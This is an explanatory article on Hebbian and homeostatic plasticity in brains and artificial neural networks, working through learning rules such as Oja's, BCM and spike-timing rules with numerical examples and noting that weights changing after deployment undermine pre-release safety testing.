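# Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity in artificial neural networks, and the safety of weights that change after deployment

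## What are Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity?

Plasticity is the ability of a network of nerve cells to change its connections with experience. In Hebbian plasticity, the connection between two cells changes according to the activity of both. It is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who set out the idea in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). Homeostatic plasticity pushes a cell's activity, or the total strength of its connections, back towards a set range. Neuroscientists have measured both in living tissue. Computer scientists have borrowed both for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, partly to build networks that keep learning while people use them.

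### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and, in most designs, passes the sum through a function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit without this function receives activations of 1.0 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.2 and 0.4, its own activation is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

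Activations change with every new input, but weights change only when some rule updates them, so a network's learning is stored in its weights. A large language model, the kind of network that runs a chatbot, has billions of weights. Training is the phase in which the weights take on useful values. Release is when developers make the network available for use, and deployment is the period of use that follows.

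The usual way to train is gradient descent. Developers feed the network an example and measure how far its output lies from the output they wanted, which for a language model is often just the next word of a text. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the output and calculates, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, write one such step as

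θ₊ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

where θ stands for all the weights together, V for the examples, L for the error on them, ∇L for the list of slopes (one for each weight) and α for the size of the step. Training repeats the step a very large number of times.

### Hebb's proposal

Hebb was trying to explain how some memories form in an instant and last for years, when a physical change in the brain presumably takes time to grow. He suggested that activity first circulates through loops of cells, perhaps for half a second or a second, and carries the memory until the growth has happened. He assumed that this growth happens when the fibre of cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, changing one or both cells so that "A's efficiency, as one of the cells firing B, is increased". Cells that respond together to the same stimulus would then gradually bind into a group, which he called a cell assembly, that can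 stay active briefly after the stimulus has gone.

Hebb introduced the rule as "a bald assumption" and described the general idea as an old one. He thought the most likely mechanism was the growth of small knobs where the fibre of one cell touches the next, but conceded that he had no direct evidence for it. His wording is narrower than the slogan that has largely replaced it, "neurons that fire together wire together", because A must take part in firing B, not just be active at the same moment.

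Hebb gave the rule in words only. Later authors usually turn it into a product. Szelogowski (2025), in *Engram Memory Encoding and Retrieval*, has the weight grow at a rate equal to a constant times the activities of the two cells. For a network that works in discrete steps, this becomes

Δw = η × x × y

Here Δw is the change in the weight, x is the activation of the unit before the connection, y is the activation of the unit after it, and η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each change.

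With a learning rate of 0.1, this rule increases the first weight of the unit described above by 0.1 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.04, from 0.2 to 0.24. The second weight grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, from 0.4 to 0.42. If the unit receives the same input again, its activation is 1.0 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.45, up from 0.4, and this stronger response to a familiar input is the memory. The next update will also be larger because y has grown, and the formula has no term that limits this growth.

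If an input's activation is zero, its weight does not change, whatever the receiving unit does. In many artificial networks activations can be negative, and the weight falls if x and y have opposite signs. Nerve cells, however, cannot fire at a negative rate, so if x and y are the firing rates of real cells, the formula can strengthen a connection or leave it unchanged, but cannot weaken it.

### What experimenters found in brains

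The first detailed evidence that a burst of activity can strengthen a connection for hours came from the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories of events. In *Long-lasting potentiation of synaptic transmission in the dentate area*, Bliss and Lømo (1973) stimulated a bundle of nerve fibres in anaesthetised rabbits with single test pulses and recorded the combined response of the cells that the fibres reach. They then delivered rapid trains of pulses, either 10 to 20 a second for 10 to 15 seconds or 100 a second for 3 to 4 seconds, and went back to single pulses. In 15 of the 18 rabbits, the response to the test pulses was stronger for between 30 minutes and 10 hours. Neuroscientists call this effect long-term potentiation.

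The trains might have altered the electrode rather than the brain, so the two experimenters changed their design, as Bliss (2024) recalls in *Pursuing Synaptic Plasticity From Cortex to LTP in the Hippocampus*. They sent test pulses through one electrode to two recording sites, and gave the rapid trains through a second electrode that reached only one of the sites. The other site served as a control in the same animal.

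Bliss and Lømo's result does not match Hebb's rule exactly. As Bliss recalls, only the first pulse in each train of 100 pulses a second made the receiving cells fire together, but potentiation still followed. That suggested that the receiving cell does not have to fire, as Hebb's wording requires. Bliss and Lømo also concluded that two separate changes caused their result. The synapses, the junctions between the fibres and the cells, passed signals on more effectively, and the receiving cells became more excitable in general. Only the change at the synapses corresponds to a change of weight. The part of the response that reflects synaptic input grew in 43% of the experiments.

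The effect was also hard to repeat. Back in London, the pair repeatedly failed to produce it with similar rabbits and the same anaesthetic, which Bliss now puts down to stress in the animals. In awake rabbits that had grown used to handling, Bliss and another colleague, Tony Gardner-Medwin, saw potentiation last a day or more. The 1973 paper conceded that whether animals use the effect in ordinary life was "another matter", in a passage quoted in the review *Long-term potentiation*. Potentiation shows that synapses can store the effects of past activity for a long time, but it does not by itself show that memories consist of such changes.

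Synapses can weaken as well. Dudek and Bear (1992), in *Homosynaptic long-term depression in area CA1 of hippocampus*, tested a theoretical prediction that input too weak to strengthen a synapse would actively weaken it. In slices of rat hippocampus, they gave one set of fibres 900 pulses, at a different rate in each experiment. At 1 to 3 pulses a second, the response fell and showed no sign of recovery for more than an hour. At 10 a second there was no lasting change, and at 50 a second the synapses usually grew stronger. Fatigue or damage is unlikely to explain the weakening, because the same number of pulses had opposite effects at different rates and the weakened synapses could still be strengthened afterwards. The change was also confined to the stimulated fibres. A rule that simply multiplies the two cells' firing rates cannot reproduce this pattern. A rule that fits needs a threshold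 for the receiving cell's response, above which an input strengthens the connection and below which the same input weakens it.

Potentiation and depression both reinforce themselves. A strengthened synapse, for example, makes the activity that strengthened it more likely. The review *Homeostatic synaptic scaling* concludes that the brain needs another process to keep overall synaptic strength normal. In 1998, researchers found a candidate in cortical nerve cells grown in a dish. They silenced the cells for two days with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops nerve cells from firing. This increased the current that a single packet of chemical transmitter produces in the receiving cell. When they used a drug that blocks inhibition, which at first made the cells fire more than usual, the current decreased.

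The explanation at the time was that each cell senses its own firing rate and multiplies the strength of all its excitatory synapses by a common factor, hence the name synaptic scaling. If a cell scales weights of 0.2 and 0.4 by 1.5, they become 0.3 and 0.6, and the second is still twice the first. The cell becomes easier to drive but keeps whatever Hebbian changes have stored in the relative strengths of its connections.

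Later work supports the effect but casts doubt on the explanation. *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* compared cultures in which tetrodotoxin had stopped all firing with cultures in which another drug blocked the main excitatory receptors and reduced firing only moderately. After 24 hours the currents were similar, at about 147% and 143% of normal, although a cell that sensed its own firing should have reacted much more strongly to complete silence. Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues (2024), in *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, report that in their earlier experiments they restored firing with flashes of light while the drug still blocked the receptors, and the excitatory synapses scaled up just as they had without the light. They also found that the scaling factor was not uniform but rose gradually from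 about 1.2 to 1.5 across most synapses.

Inhibitory synapses fit the original 1998 account more closely. In the same laboratory's cultures, they shrank to about half their strength when firing fell and stayed at normal strength when light restored firing. Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues therefore regard inhibitory synapses as the better candidate for the mechanism that keeps firing steady. An artificial rule that multiplies all of a unit's weights by one number is closer to the 1998 account than to later findings.

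### Local rules and gradient descent

The Hebbian formula changes a connection using only the activations of the two units it joins. Rules that use only information available at the connection are called local. Homeostatic rules can be local too, since a unit can compare its own recent activity with a set range without any information from the rest of the network.

Gradient descent also needs an error signal that starts at the output. Suppose the example unit's activation should have been 1.0 instead of 0.4. With the usual squared error and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes each weight by 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.4) × x, which adds 0.06 to the first weight and 0.03 to the second. If the activation should have been 0, gradient descent subtracts 0.04 and 0.02, the same amounts that the Hebbian rule added. The Hebbian rule makes the same change in both cases because it has no term for the correct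 activation.

With one unit, the error is easy to find. In a network with many layers, a weight near the input affects the output through everything in between, and backpropagation has to calculate that effect. Etter (2025) surveys brain-inspired learning methods in *The brain as a blueprint* and argues that brains probably do not learn by backpropagation, partly because the error signal at each layer depends on the output of the entire network. Backpropagation also requires exact copies of the forward weights for its backward calculation, and it separates learning from use, which seems unlikely in a brain. Etter adds that nobody yet knows the precise rule by which biological synapses change. Hebb's rule is therefore a plausible part of how brains learn, but it is not established as a full account.

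Local rules appeal to engineers because they need no backward pass and no correct answers, so they can run every time the network handles an input. However, a local rule does not measure whether a change made the network better or worse at its task. Gradient descent can also run after release wherever an error is available, and Bakman and colleagues point out that developers often update language models already in use, sometimes while the model is working on a problem.

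### Frozen models and plastic networks

Most AI systems in use have followed a simpler pattern, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model's weights do not change after release. Its responses can still change during a conversation, because the earlier part of the conversation is part of its input and alters its activations. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* describes this pattern as eroding through memory features, external stores of information, and emerging methods that update the weights themselves.

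A plastic network has a built-in rule that keeps changing its weights while it is in use. Two identical copies released to different users will develop different weights as they process different inputs. If the example unit had been tested with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, a single input after release would have moved them to 0.24 and 0.42. This is a safety problem because the network in use is no longer the one that testers examined. How much their results still apply depends on how far, and in which direction, the weights have moved since.

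## Why does a plain Hebbian rule run away, and which rules stop it?

A short calculation shows that a plain Hebbian rule makes the weights grow without limit, in a direction that depends almost entirely on which inputs tend to be active together. Researchers have proposed many remedies, most of which stop the growth by restricting what the weights can store, though the restrictions differ a good deal.

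### How the growth arises

Take a unit with two inputs whose activation is just the weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Under the rule Δw = η × x × y, the first weight changes by

Δw₁ = η (x₁x₁ w₁ + x₁x₂ w₂)

and the second by the same expression with the roles of the inputs swapped. If learning is slow, no single input matters much, and the products x₁x₁, x₁x₂ and x₂x₂ can give way to their averages over many inputs. Mathematicians arrange these averages in a square table, the input correlation matrix C. With w for the list of weights, one average step is then

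w(next) = w + η C w = (I + η C) w

where I is the matrix that leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Every step multiplies the weights by the same matrix, much as compound interest multiplies a balance.

Suppose both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that C has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The learning rate is 0.1 and the weights start at 0.6 and 0.4. The first weight grows by 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.092, to 0.692. The second grows by 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.088, to 0.488.

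To make later steps easier to follow, we can split each weight into a part that both weights share and a part by which they differ: 0.6 = 0.5 + 0.1 and 0.4 = 0.5 − 0.1. C multiplies the shared part by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the difference by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and never mixes them. Each step therefore multiplies the shared part by 1 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.18 and the difference by only 1.02. After 20 steps the shared part is 27 times as large as at the start, the difference is 1.5 times as large, and the weights are 13.85 and 13.55. The first weight began 50% larger than the second and is now 2% larger. After 40 steps the shared part is about 750 times as large as at the start.

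An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The same calculation applies with thousands of inputs. The weights grow along each eigenvector of C at a different rate, and growth along the one with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. Braun's lecture slides *Hebbian plasticity* (2021) state that, in general, the weights of linear units grow fastest along the dominant eigenvector and never reach a steady state.

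The weights run away even without averaging. Lecture slides from MIT show that the squared length of the weight vector (the sum of the squared weights) grows at a rate proportional to y², so the vector never shrinks, and any input that drives the unit makes it longer. A lower learning rate only slows the growth. At 0.01, the 27-fold growth takes about 186 steps instead of 20.

Letting every weight decay at a fixed rate doesn't help much either. If the weights in the example also lost 10% at each step, the shared part would still grow by a factor of 1.08 per step. If they lost 20%, everything would shrink towards zero. Only a loss of exactly 18% would keep the shared part constant, and that figure changes with the inputs. Sejnowski, Chattarji and Stanton (1989), in *Induction of Synaptic Plasticity by Hebbian Covariance in the Hippocampus*, add that such decay erases the stored information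 as fast as it shrinks the weights.

### Bounds and normalisation

Better remedies stop the growth, but they leave the same two weights at quite different values. Every row of the table uses a learning rate of 0.1, and weights in the subtraction row cannot fall below zero.

| Remedy | Weights after 20 steps | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.85 and 13.55 | No limit |
| Upper bound of 1 on each weight | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
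| Division, which keeps the total at 1 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Subtraction, which keeps the total at 1 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1 and 0 |
| Oja's rule | 0.71 and 0.70 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

The crudest remedy is a hard bound, which leaves the Hebbian rule unchanged but holds any weight that would pass the limit at the limit. In the example, the first weight reaches 1 at the fourth step and the second at the fifth, after which the two are equal. Course slides from Texas A&M University describe the possible problem with bounds as every weight ending at the maximum. If that happens, the unit is stable but has stored nothing.

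Normalisation keeps some measure of the total weight fixed, so one weight can grow only if others shrink. After the first Hebbian step the weights are 0.692 and 0.488, which add up to 1.18. Multiplicative normalisation brings the total back to 1 by dividing both by 1.18, giving 0.586 and 0.414. Subtractive normalisation does so by taking 0.09 from each, giving 0.602 and 0.398. The gap between the weights was 0.2 at the start. Division narrows it to 0.173, while subtraction leaves it wider, at 0.204.

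Division multiplies the gap between the two weights by 1.02/1.18, or 0.86, at each step, so the gap shrinks toward zero. Subtraction takes the same amount from both weights and doesn't affect the gap, which grows by 2% a step until the smaller weight hits zero at step 82. Course notes from Columbia University derive the same result for two groups of inputs. Kenneth Miller and David MacKay had shown in 1994 that, in the general case, division leads to the dominant eigenvector, while subtraction drives almost every weight to its minimum or maximum.

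Whether division or subtraction is better depends on the task. If the two inputs came from a pair of eyes, division would produce a unit that responds to both equally, and subtraction would produce one that responds to only one eye. Division loses small differences between inputs, even though the unit began with a clear preference. With subtraction, nearly all gradation is lost, and a slight initial advantage can determine which input survives.

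The choice between division and subtraction also matters when several units compete and only the one with the strongest response learns. Goodhill and Barrow (1994), in *The Role of Weight Normalization in Competitive Learning*, found that division spreads the units' weights evenly over the typical inputs, whereas subtraction pushes them towards extreme inputs. Some robot controllers instead divide by the largest weight. In all of these schemes, the change to a connection depends on the unit's other weights as well as on the activations of the two units it joins.

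### Oja's rule

The Finnish researcher Erkki Oja found a way round this last problem. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, started from multiplicative normalisation and kept the length of the weight vector, rather than the sum of the weights, equal to one. Each step adds the Hebbian change and divides by the new length:

w(next) = (w + η y x) / |w + η y x|

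If w has length one, the squared length of the top line is 1 + 2ηy² plus a term in η², because adding up the products of weights and inputs gives y itself. For a small learning rate the length is therefore about 1 + ηy², and dividing by it is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy². Multiplying out and dropping everything in η² leaves

Δw = η y (x − y w)

The first term, ηyx, is the plain Hebbian change. The second, −ηy²w, is a leak that grows with the unit's activation, so it becomes strong when the unit starts to run away. The rule is local again because the formula has no sum over the other weights, and each connection needs only its own input, its own weight and the unit's activation.

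On average, the Hebbian part grows each eigenvector's share of the weights at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, and the leak shrinks every share at a rate proportional to the average of y². When that average reaches 1.8 in the example, the shared part stops changing and the difference is multiplied by 0.84 at each step. Oja proved that the weights settle at length one along the dominant eigenvector, in either direction, provided one eigenvalue is larger than the rest and the starting weights are not exactly perpendicular to that eigenvector.

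The result is the first principal component of the inputs. For inputs that average zero, this is the weighted sum that varies most among all those with weights of length one. It is a sensible way to summarize many inputs in a single number. When the input is one fixed pattern plus random noise, the weights converge to the pattern, and the unit becomes a good detector for it.

The unit discards everything else in the input. In the example, its activation after learning is 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, which captures 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%. The other 10% lies in the difference between the inputs, and the unit no longer responds to it. If a task depended on which input was larger, this unit would be useless for it, and the rule would not correct that.

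The proof also assumes that the statistics of the inputs stay the same and that the learning rate falls towards zero, conditions that a network in use may not meet. With a fixed rate, the weights keep adapting to the current inputs. If the correlation in the example switched from 0.8 to −0.8 after step 20, the weights would change to roughly 0.7 and −0.7 within about 60 steps, and the earlier solution would be lost.

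Whether Oja's rule keeps the weights bounded also depends on the learning rate. With the rate of 0.1 used here and an eigenvalue of 1.8, a small error in the weight vector's length near the end point is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.64 at each average step, so it shrinks toward zero. Above a learning rate of about 0.56, each correction overshoots by more than the error itself, and the length no longer settles. Inputs three times as strong raise the eigenvalue ninefold and lower that limit to about 0.06, so a rate of 0.1 is then too high. Oja's rule is therefore stable for inputs of a known size, and a designer who expects larger ones after release has to rescale them or choose a lower learning rate.

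### Several units

Applying Oja's rule separately to ten units that receive the same inputs gives ten copies of the same component. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, solved this by putting the units in order. The first unit follows Oja's rule, and each later unit applies the same rule to what remains of the input after subtracting the earlier units' contributions.

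Suppose the first unit in the example has finished learning and the input is 1.0 and 0.5. Its activation is 0.71 × 1.5 = 1.06, and multiplying this by its weights gives a contribution of 0.75 to each input. The second unit learns from what remains, 0.25 and −0.25. The remainders are always equal and opposite, so the second unit settles on the difference between the inputs, and the two units together represent the input without loss. Sanger proved that M units with random starting weights converge to the first M eigenvectors, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, again with a learning rate that falls towards zero.

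Sanger tried the rule on a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into blocks of 8 by 8. A network with 64 inputs and 8 outputs was trained on the blocks in two passes. The 8 outputs, stored in 23 bits per block instead of 512, could rebuild each block with an average error of 4.3% of the variance. The same weights also worked on a photograph of a dog that was not used in training, with an error of 2.3% at 35 bits per block. Sanger attributed this to the similar statistics of the two pictures. This is also the method's limit, because the weights suit inputs that resemble those they were trained on.

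Each unit learns from what the earlier ones leave behind, so errors build up along the chain, and Sanger concedes that accuracy is poor beyond the first few components. The local version of the rule also requires each output to inhibit the inputs through connections that exactly match the forward weights and change with them, much like the copied weights that backpropagation needs.

*Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) builds on these rules. It uses a version without a fixed order of units, which subtracts every unit's contribution from the input to all of them. It also forbids negative weights and rescales the activations to between 0 and 1. On three collections of video clips with sound, the resulting networks retained less information about the input for a given amount of task-relevant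 information, and classified slightly less accurately on some collections.

### Rules that also weaken connections

The remedies so far weaken connections by limiting the total. Another group of rules sets a specific condition under which a connection weakens, as the experiments on depression suggest brains do. Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (1982) argue in *Theory for the Development of Neuron Selectivity* that any usable form of Hebb's principle needs such a condition, as precise as the one for strengthening. If weights can only rise, they all reach their maximum and the unit responds to every input alike.

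The covariance rule, which Terrence Sejnowski developed in *Storing covariance with nonlinearly interacting neurons* (1977), compares both activations with their own recent averages:

Δw = η (x − average x)(y − average y)

Suppose two cells each fire 10 times a second on average. If both rise to 15, the change is η × 5 × 5, and the connection strengthens. If one rises to 15 while the other falls to 5, the change is η × 5 × (−5), and the connection weakens, whichever cell rises. Oddly, the connection also strengthens when both fall to 5, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, even though neither cell is very active.

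Sejnowski, Chattarji and Stanton tested the covariance rule in slices of hippocampus. Five times a second, they gave one set of fibres a strong burst of pulses and another set, which reached the same cells, a single weak shock. The weak shocks had no lasting effect alone. The connections that received them grew stronger when the shocks coincided with the bursts, and weakened for at least 30 minutes and up to 3 hours when the shocks fell between the bursts. A mixture of the two timings, with no overall covariance, produced no net change.

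This is good evidence that timing relative to other inputs determines the sign of the change, but it supports only part of the formula. Under the rule, the strong bursts alone should have weakened the silent connections, but they did not measurably do so. Other laboratories had seen this weakening, though it took stronger stimulation and did not last as long as potentiation. Sejnowski and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may only approximate the covariance.

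The covariance rule does not prevent runaway growth. In the worked example the inputs average zero, so subtracting the averages changes nothing and the shared part still grows by a factor of 1.18 a step. The rule slows growth when the averages are not zero, as with firing rates. If both inputs averaged 2 with the same variance and correlation, the plain rule would multiply the shared part by 1.98 a step, mostly because both inputs are always active. The covariance rule would reduce that factor to 1.18, but stopping the growth would still require a bound or normalisation.

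Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro's own rule, usually called the BCM rule after their initials, does limit growth. The weight changes in proportion to the input x and to a function φ of the unit's response:

Δw = η φ x

The function φ is negative when the response y is below a threshold θ, positive when it is above θ, and zero when there is no response. A simple choice is φ = y(y − θ). This kind of threshold fits Dudek and Bear's results.

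A fixed threshold does not keep the weight stable. Suppose one input is always 1, so that the response equals the weight, and θ is fixed at 1. A response of 0.9 gives φ = −0.09, and the weight drifts down to zero. A response of 1.1 gives φ = +0.11, and the weight grows without limit. In Bienenstock and colleagues' rule, the threshold moves with the unit's average response and changes proportionally more than that average does. If the threshold equals the square of the average, a steady response of 0.9 puts it at 0.81 and the weight rises, while a steady response of 1.1 puts it at 1.21 and the weight falls. In both cases the weight returns to 1. If the threshold equaled the average itself, φ would be zero at every steady response and the weight would not return to 1.

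With more than one input pattern, the sliding threshold also makes the unit selective. Suppose two patterns occur equally often. At first both responses are small but above the threshold, so both grow. The threshold rises faster and overtakes the weaker response, which then shrinks while the stronger one keeps growing. If the threshold is the square of the average response, the unit ends with a response of 4 to one pattern and 0 to the other. The average is then 2 and the threshold is 4, so neither response changes.

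Bienenstock and colleagues proved that this happens from any starting weights if the two patterns differ and do not point in opposing directions. They describe it as competition between patterns over time, whereas normalisation makes connections compete. With two similar patterns of equal strength, Oja's rule would settle the weights midway between them, and the neuron would respond to both.

Under the BCM rule, a unit becomes selective for one pattern and loses its response to the others. Which pattern it prefers can depend on the order in which the inputs arrive, so identical units may end up with different preferences. The proofs cover only small sets of patterns or patterns with little overlap, though simulations did well in harder cases. If patterns point in strongly opposing directions, the weights may cycle indefinitely. High selectivity also needs negative weights. In one simulation,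 replacing them with zero cut selectivity from 0.81 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means an equal response to every pattern.

Cooper and Bear, in *The BCM theory of synapse modification at 30*, credit the theory with leading experimenters to basic properties of synapses. Dudek and Bear's result supports the existence of a threshold, but does not by itself show that the threshold slides. The sliding threshold is itself a kind of homeostatic plasticity, and it works only if it adjusts quickly enough as the weights change.

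Spike-timing-dependent plasticity depends on the timing of individual spikes, the brief pulses that nerve cells send, rather than on firing rates. The connection strengthens if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires shortly after. This is closer to Hebb's wording than the product formula is, because a spike can help fire another cell only if it arrives first. In a textbook model from EPFL in Lausanne, the weight changes abruptly whenever a spike arrives and whenever the receiving cell fires.

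In a common version of the rule, the effect fades exponentially with the gap between the two spikes. Suppose the largest strengthening is 0.0100, the largest weakening is 0.0105, and both fade with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A sending spike that comes 10 milliseconds before the receiving spike then adds 0.0061 to the weight, and one that comes 10 milliseconds after subtracts 0.0064. If the two cells fire independently, every gap is equally likely, so weakening slightly outweighs strengthening and the connection weakens. Inputs that tend to arrive together are strengthened more, because together they can make the cell fire just after they arrive.

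That advantage reinforces itself, however, because a strong connection makes the receiving cell fire soon after the sending one, which is the timing that strengthens the connection again. Modellers therefore usually add a hard bound or make the strengthening smaller as the weight grows. A hard bound tends to push weights to the extremes, as subtractive normalisation does. Smaller strengthening keeps them in the middle of the range but separates strong inputs from weak ones less sharply. The rule also needs spike times, which units in most artificial networks don't have because they pass on a single number for each input. Engineers can therefore use the rule directly only in spiking networks, whose units imitate the pulses of real cells.

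## What does homeostasis add, and how fast must it act?

Most of the remedies so far limit a unit's weights, which controls its activity only indirectly. Homeostatic rules compare a unit's recent average activity with a target and adjust the unit until the two roughly agree. This can prevent runaway Hebbian growth, but only if the correction keeps pace with it, and the homeostasis that experimenters have measured in brains looks much too slow.

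### Three ways to hold a unit near its target

Let a be the unit's recent average activity and r its target. The algorithm that corresponds to synaptic scaling multiplies every weight of the unit by the same factor:

w(next) = w × (1 + b (r − a))

The constant b sets the strength of the correction. The factor is above 1 when the unit has been too quiet and below 1 when it has been too active. *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017) gives 0.78 as an example.

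As in the 1998 account of real cells, scaling preserves the ratios between weights that the Hebbian rule produced. Multiplying all of a linear unit's weights by one factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so its response to every input falls by 22% and its relative responses to different patterns don't change. Normalisation by division also multiplies all the weights by one number, but it holds the total weight constant, whereas scaling holds the activity constant. A unit with faint inputs therefore ends up with larger weights under scaling.

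A second mechanism leaves the weights alone and adjusts how easily the unit responds. If z is the weighted sum of the inputs and T is the unit's own threshold, then

y = max(0, z − T), with T(next) = T + c (a − r)

where c is a small constant. An overactive unit raises its threshold and a quiet one lowers it. This takes the same amount, not the same fraction, off every response. Sums of 1.0 and 0.6 give responses of 1.0 and 0.6 when T is 0, but 0.6 and 0.2 when T is 0.4, so the unit becomes more selective as its threshold rises. Some models adjust a gain instead, a number that multiplies the unit's output, which has the same effect on the output of a linear unit as scaling all its weights.

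The third mechanism is the moving threshold for plasticity in the BCM rule. With a target r, a standard form is

Δw = η x y (y − θ), with θ = a² / r

Moving θ affects only the direction of the next weight change, not the unit's response to the current input. This mechanism therefore works through the Hebbian rule and can act no faster than that rule.

### A worked example

Take a unit with one input that is always 1, so that its activity equals its weight. The Hebbian rule adds 10% to the weight at every step, and scaling then corrects it towards a target of 1:

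w(next) = 1.1 × w × (1 + b (1 − w))

The weight stops changing when the scaling factor exactly undoes the growth, which means that the factor equals 1/1.1, or 0.909. This happens at

w = 1 + 0.0909 / b

With b = 0.5 the weight settles at 1.18 in about five steps. With b = 0.01 it reaches 4.9 after 20 steps and eventually settles at about 10. Growth is bounded in both cases, but a unit ten times as active as its target is hardly under control. The weight never settles at 1, because the correction there would be zero and the growth would continue.

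The outcome depends on how fast the correction is relative to the growth. If the Hebbian rule added only 0.1% a step, the weak correction of b = 0.01 would hold the weight at 1.10. Above about b = 1.7, the correction is too strong. Each correction overshoots by more than the error it removes, and the weight no longer settles.

In practice a unit has to average its activity over time, so the correction responds to past activity. Suppose the example uses b = 0.5, which is stable without a delay, but the correction depends on the activity two steps earlier. Starting from 1, the weight climbs to 1.39, drops to 0.96, climbs to 1.42 and drops to 0.93, and over the first 30 steps each swing is a little wider than the one before. With a delay of five steps, the weight rises to 1.85, falls to 0.19 and then climbs to nearly 7.

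Zenke and Gerstner show this in Oja's rule, whose leak term normally responds immediately to the unit's activation. They replaced that activation with its running average. The unit settled smoothly when the averaging time was a tenth of the learning time (1/η), but its activity oscillated when the averaging time was twice the learning time. The stability of the BCM rule also depends on the ratio of these two times.

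### The timescale problem

Experimenters can induce Hebbian changes within seconds to minutes. Synaptic scaling takes about a day in cultured cells, according to the review *Models of Metaplasticity*, and two to three days in the visual cortex of living animals after an abrupt change in their vision. Models of plastic networks usually normalise or rescale weights within seconds. Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017) call this mismatch a paradox in *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*. At its measured speed, homeostasis seems too slow to stabilise Hebbian learning, and modellers who relied on it typically had to make it orders of magnitude faster.

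Oja's rule has no natural unit of time, so testing whether an hour is too slow for homeostasis requires a model with rates fitted to experiments. Zenke and others ran an earlier simulation of this kind, which Zenke and Gerstner review. They put a fitted spike-timing rule into a recurrent network, in which cells drive one another, and started it in a quiet, irregular state. They added either synaptic scaling or a sliding threshold and looked for the longest averaging time that kept the network stable. Activity ran away when the averaging time exceeded a limit somewhere between seconds and minutes.

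Zenke and Gerstner say that any published value for this limit could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, since it depends on details such as the background firing rate, but they think a factor of 100 is unlikely. Even if the true limit were ten minutes, scaling that takes a day would be 144 times too slow. The problem is worse in large recurrent networks, where many plastic connections amplify an instability together unless the modeller lowers the learning rate in proportion to their number.

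The review also covers work by Toyoizumi and colleagues on how the visual cortex changes after an animal loses the use of one eye. A fast sliding threshold kept their model stable but fitted the measurements poorly, and a slow one made the model unstable. In their final model, potentiation and depression saturate by themselves, which keeps it stable, and slow homeostasis is added only to match the data. This supports Zenke and Gerstner's main claim that something fast must limit Hebbian change, but it doesn't establish what that is.

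### Why faster homeostasis is not enough

Running the same homeostasis at high speed is a flawed fix because cells signal by departing from their average rate, and fast compensation suppresses departures that last. If compensation acts within 2 seconds, the cell still responds to a stimulus that changes every half second, but its response to one that lasts more than 5 seconds fades as the weights adjust.

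In a simulation from the review, one cell received 40 inputs that switched between low and high firing rates and 400 that stayed at 2 pulses a second. With a sliding threshold that averaged over an hour, all the weights ran to their limits. With one that averaged over 10 seconds, the rule kept the firing rate under control by unlearning the cell's response to the 40 inputs that carried the signal, which ended up with weaker connections than the other 400.

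Zenke and Gerstner therefore propose a permitted range of activity instead of a single target. One fast process would act only when activity is too high and another only when it is too low. Between these limits the Hebbian rule would operate freely and, because it is unstable there, push the cell towards one end or the other. The cell would then have two stable states for a given stimulus, which could represent a memory in use and a memory at rest. Neither state would fade merely because the cell had stayed in it for a long time.

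For the upper limit, their main candidate is heterosynaptic depression, in which bursts of firing in the receiving cell weaken its connections generally, including inactive ones. This weakening resembles the leak in Oja's rule but grows much more steeply with activity, so it has little effect at ordinary firing rates. For the lower limit, they suggest a slight strengthening of connections that depends only on the sending cell's activity, a process they call hypothetical. A simulated network with both processes formed and recalled groups of cells while its weights kept changing.

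The biological evidence for fast stabilising mechanisms is thin. Some forms of heterosynaptic depression are fast, but experimenters usually record from one pathway or a few connections. Zenke and Gerstner argue that a change too small to notice at a single connection could still stabilise a cell when it occurs at thousands. That is plausible, but it makes their proposal hard to refute with existing data. They also think hard bounds on single weights would not be enough, because all the connections could still grow to the bound together.

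Slow homeostasis still has a role in this account, because the two fast processes alone would let a cell stay silent forever or let every cell in a network learn the same feature. Mechanisms that average activity over hours could lower the threshold of a cell that never fires and adjust inhibition across the network so that only some cells respond to each stimulus.

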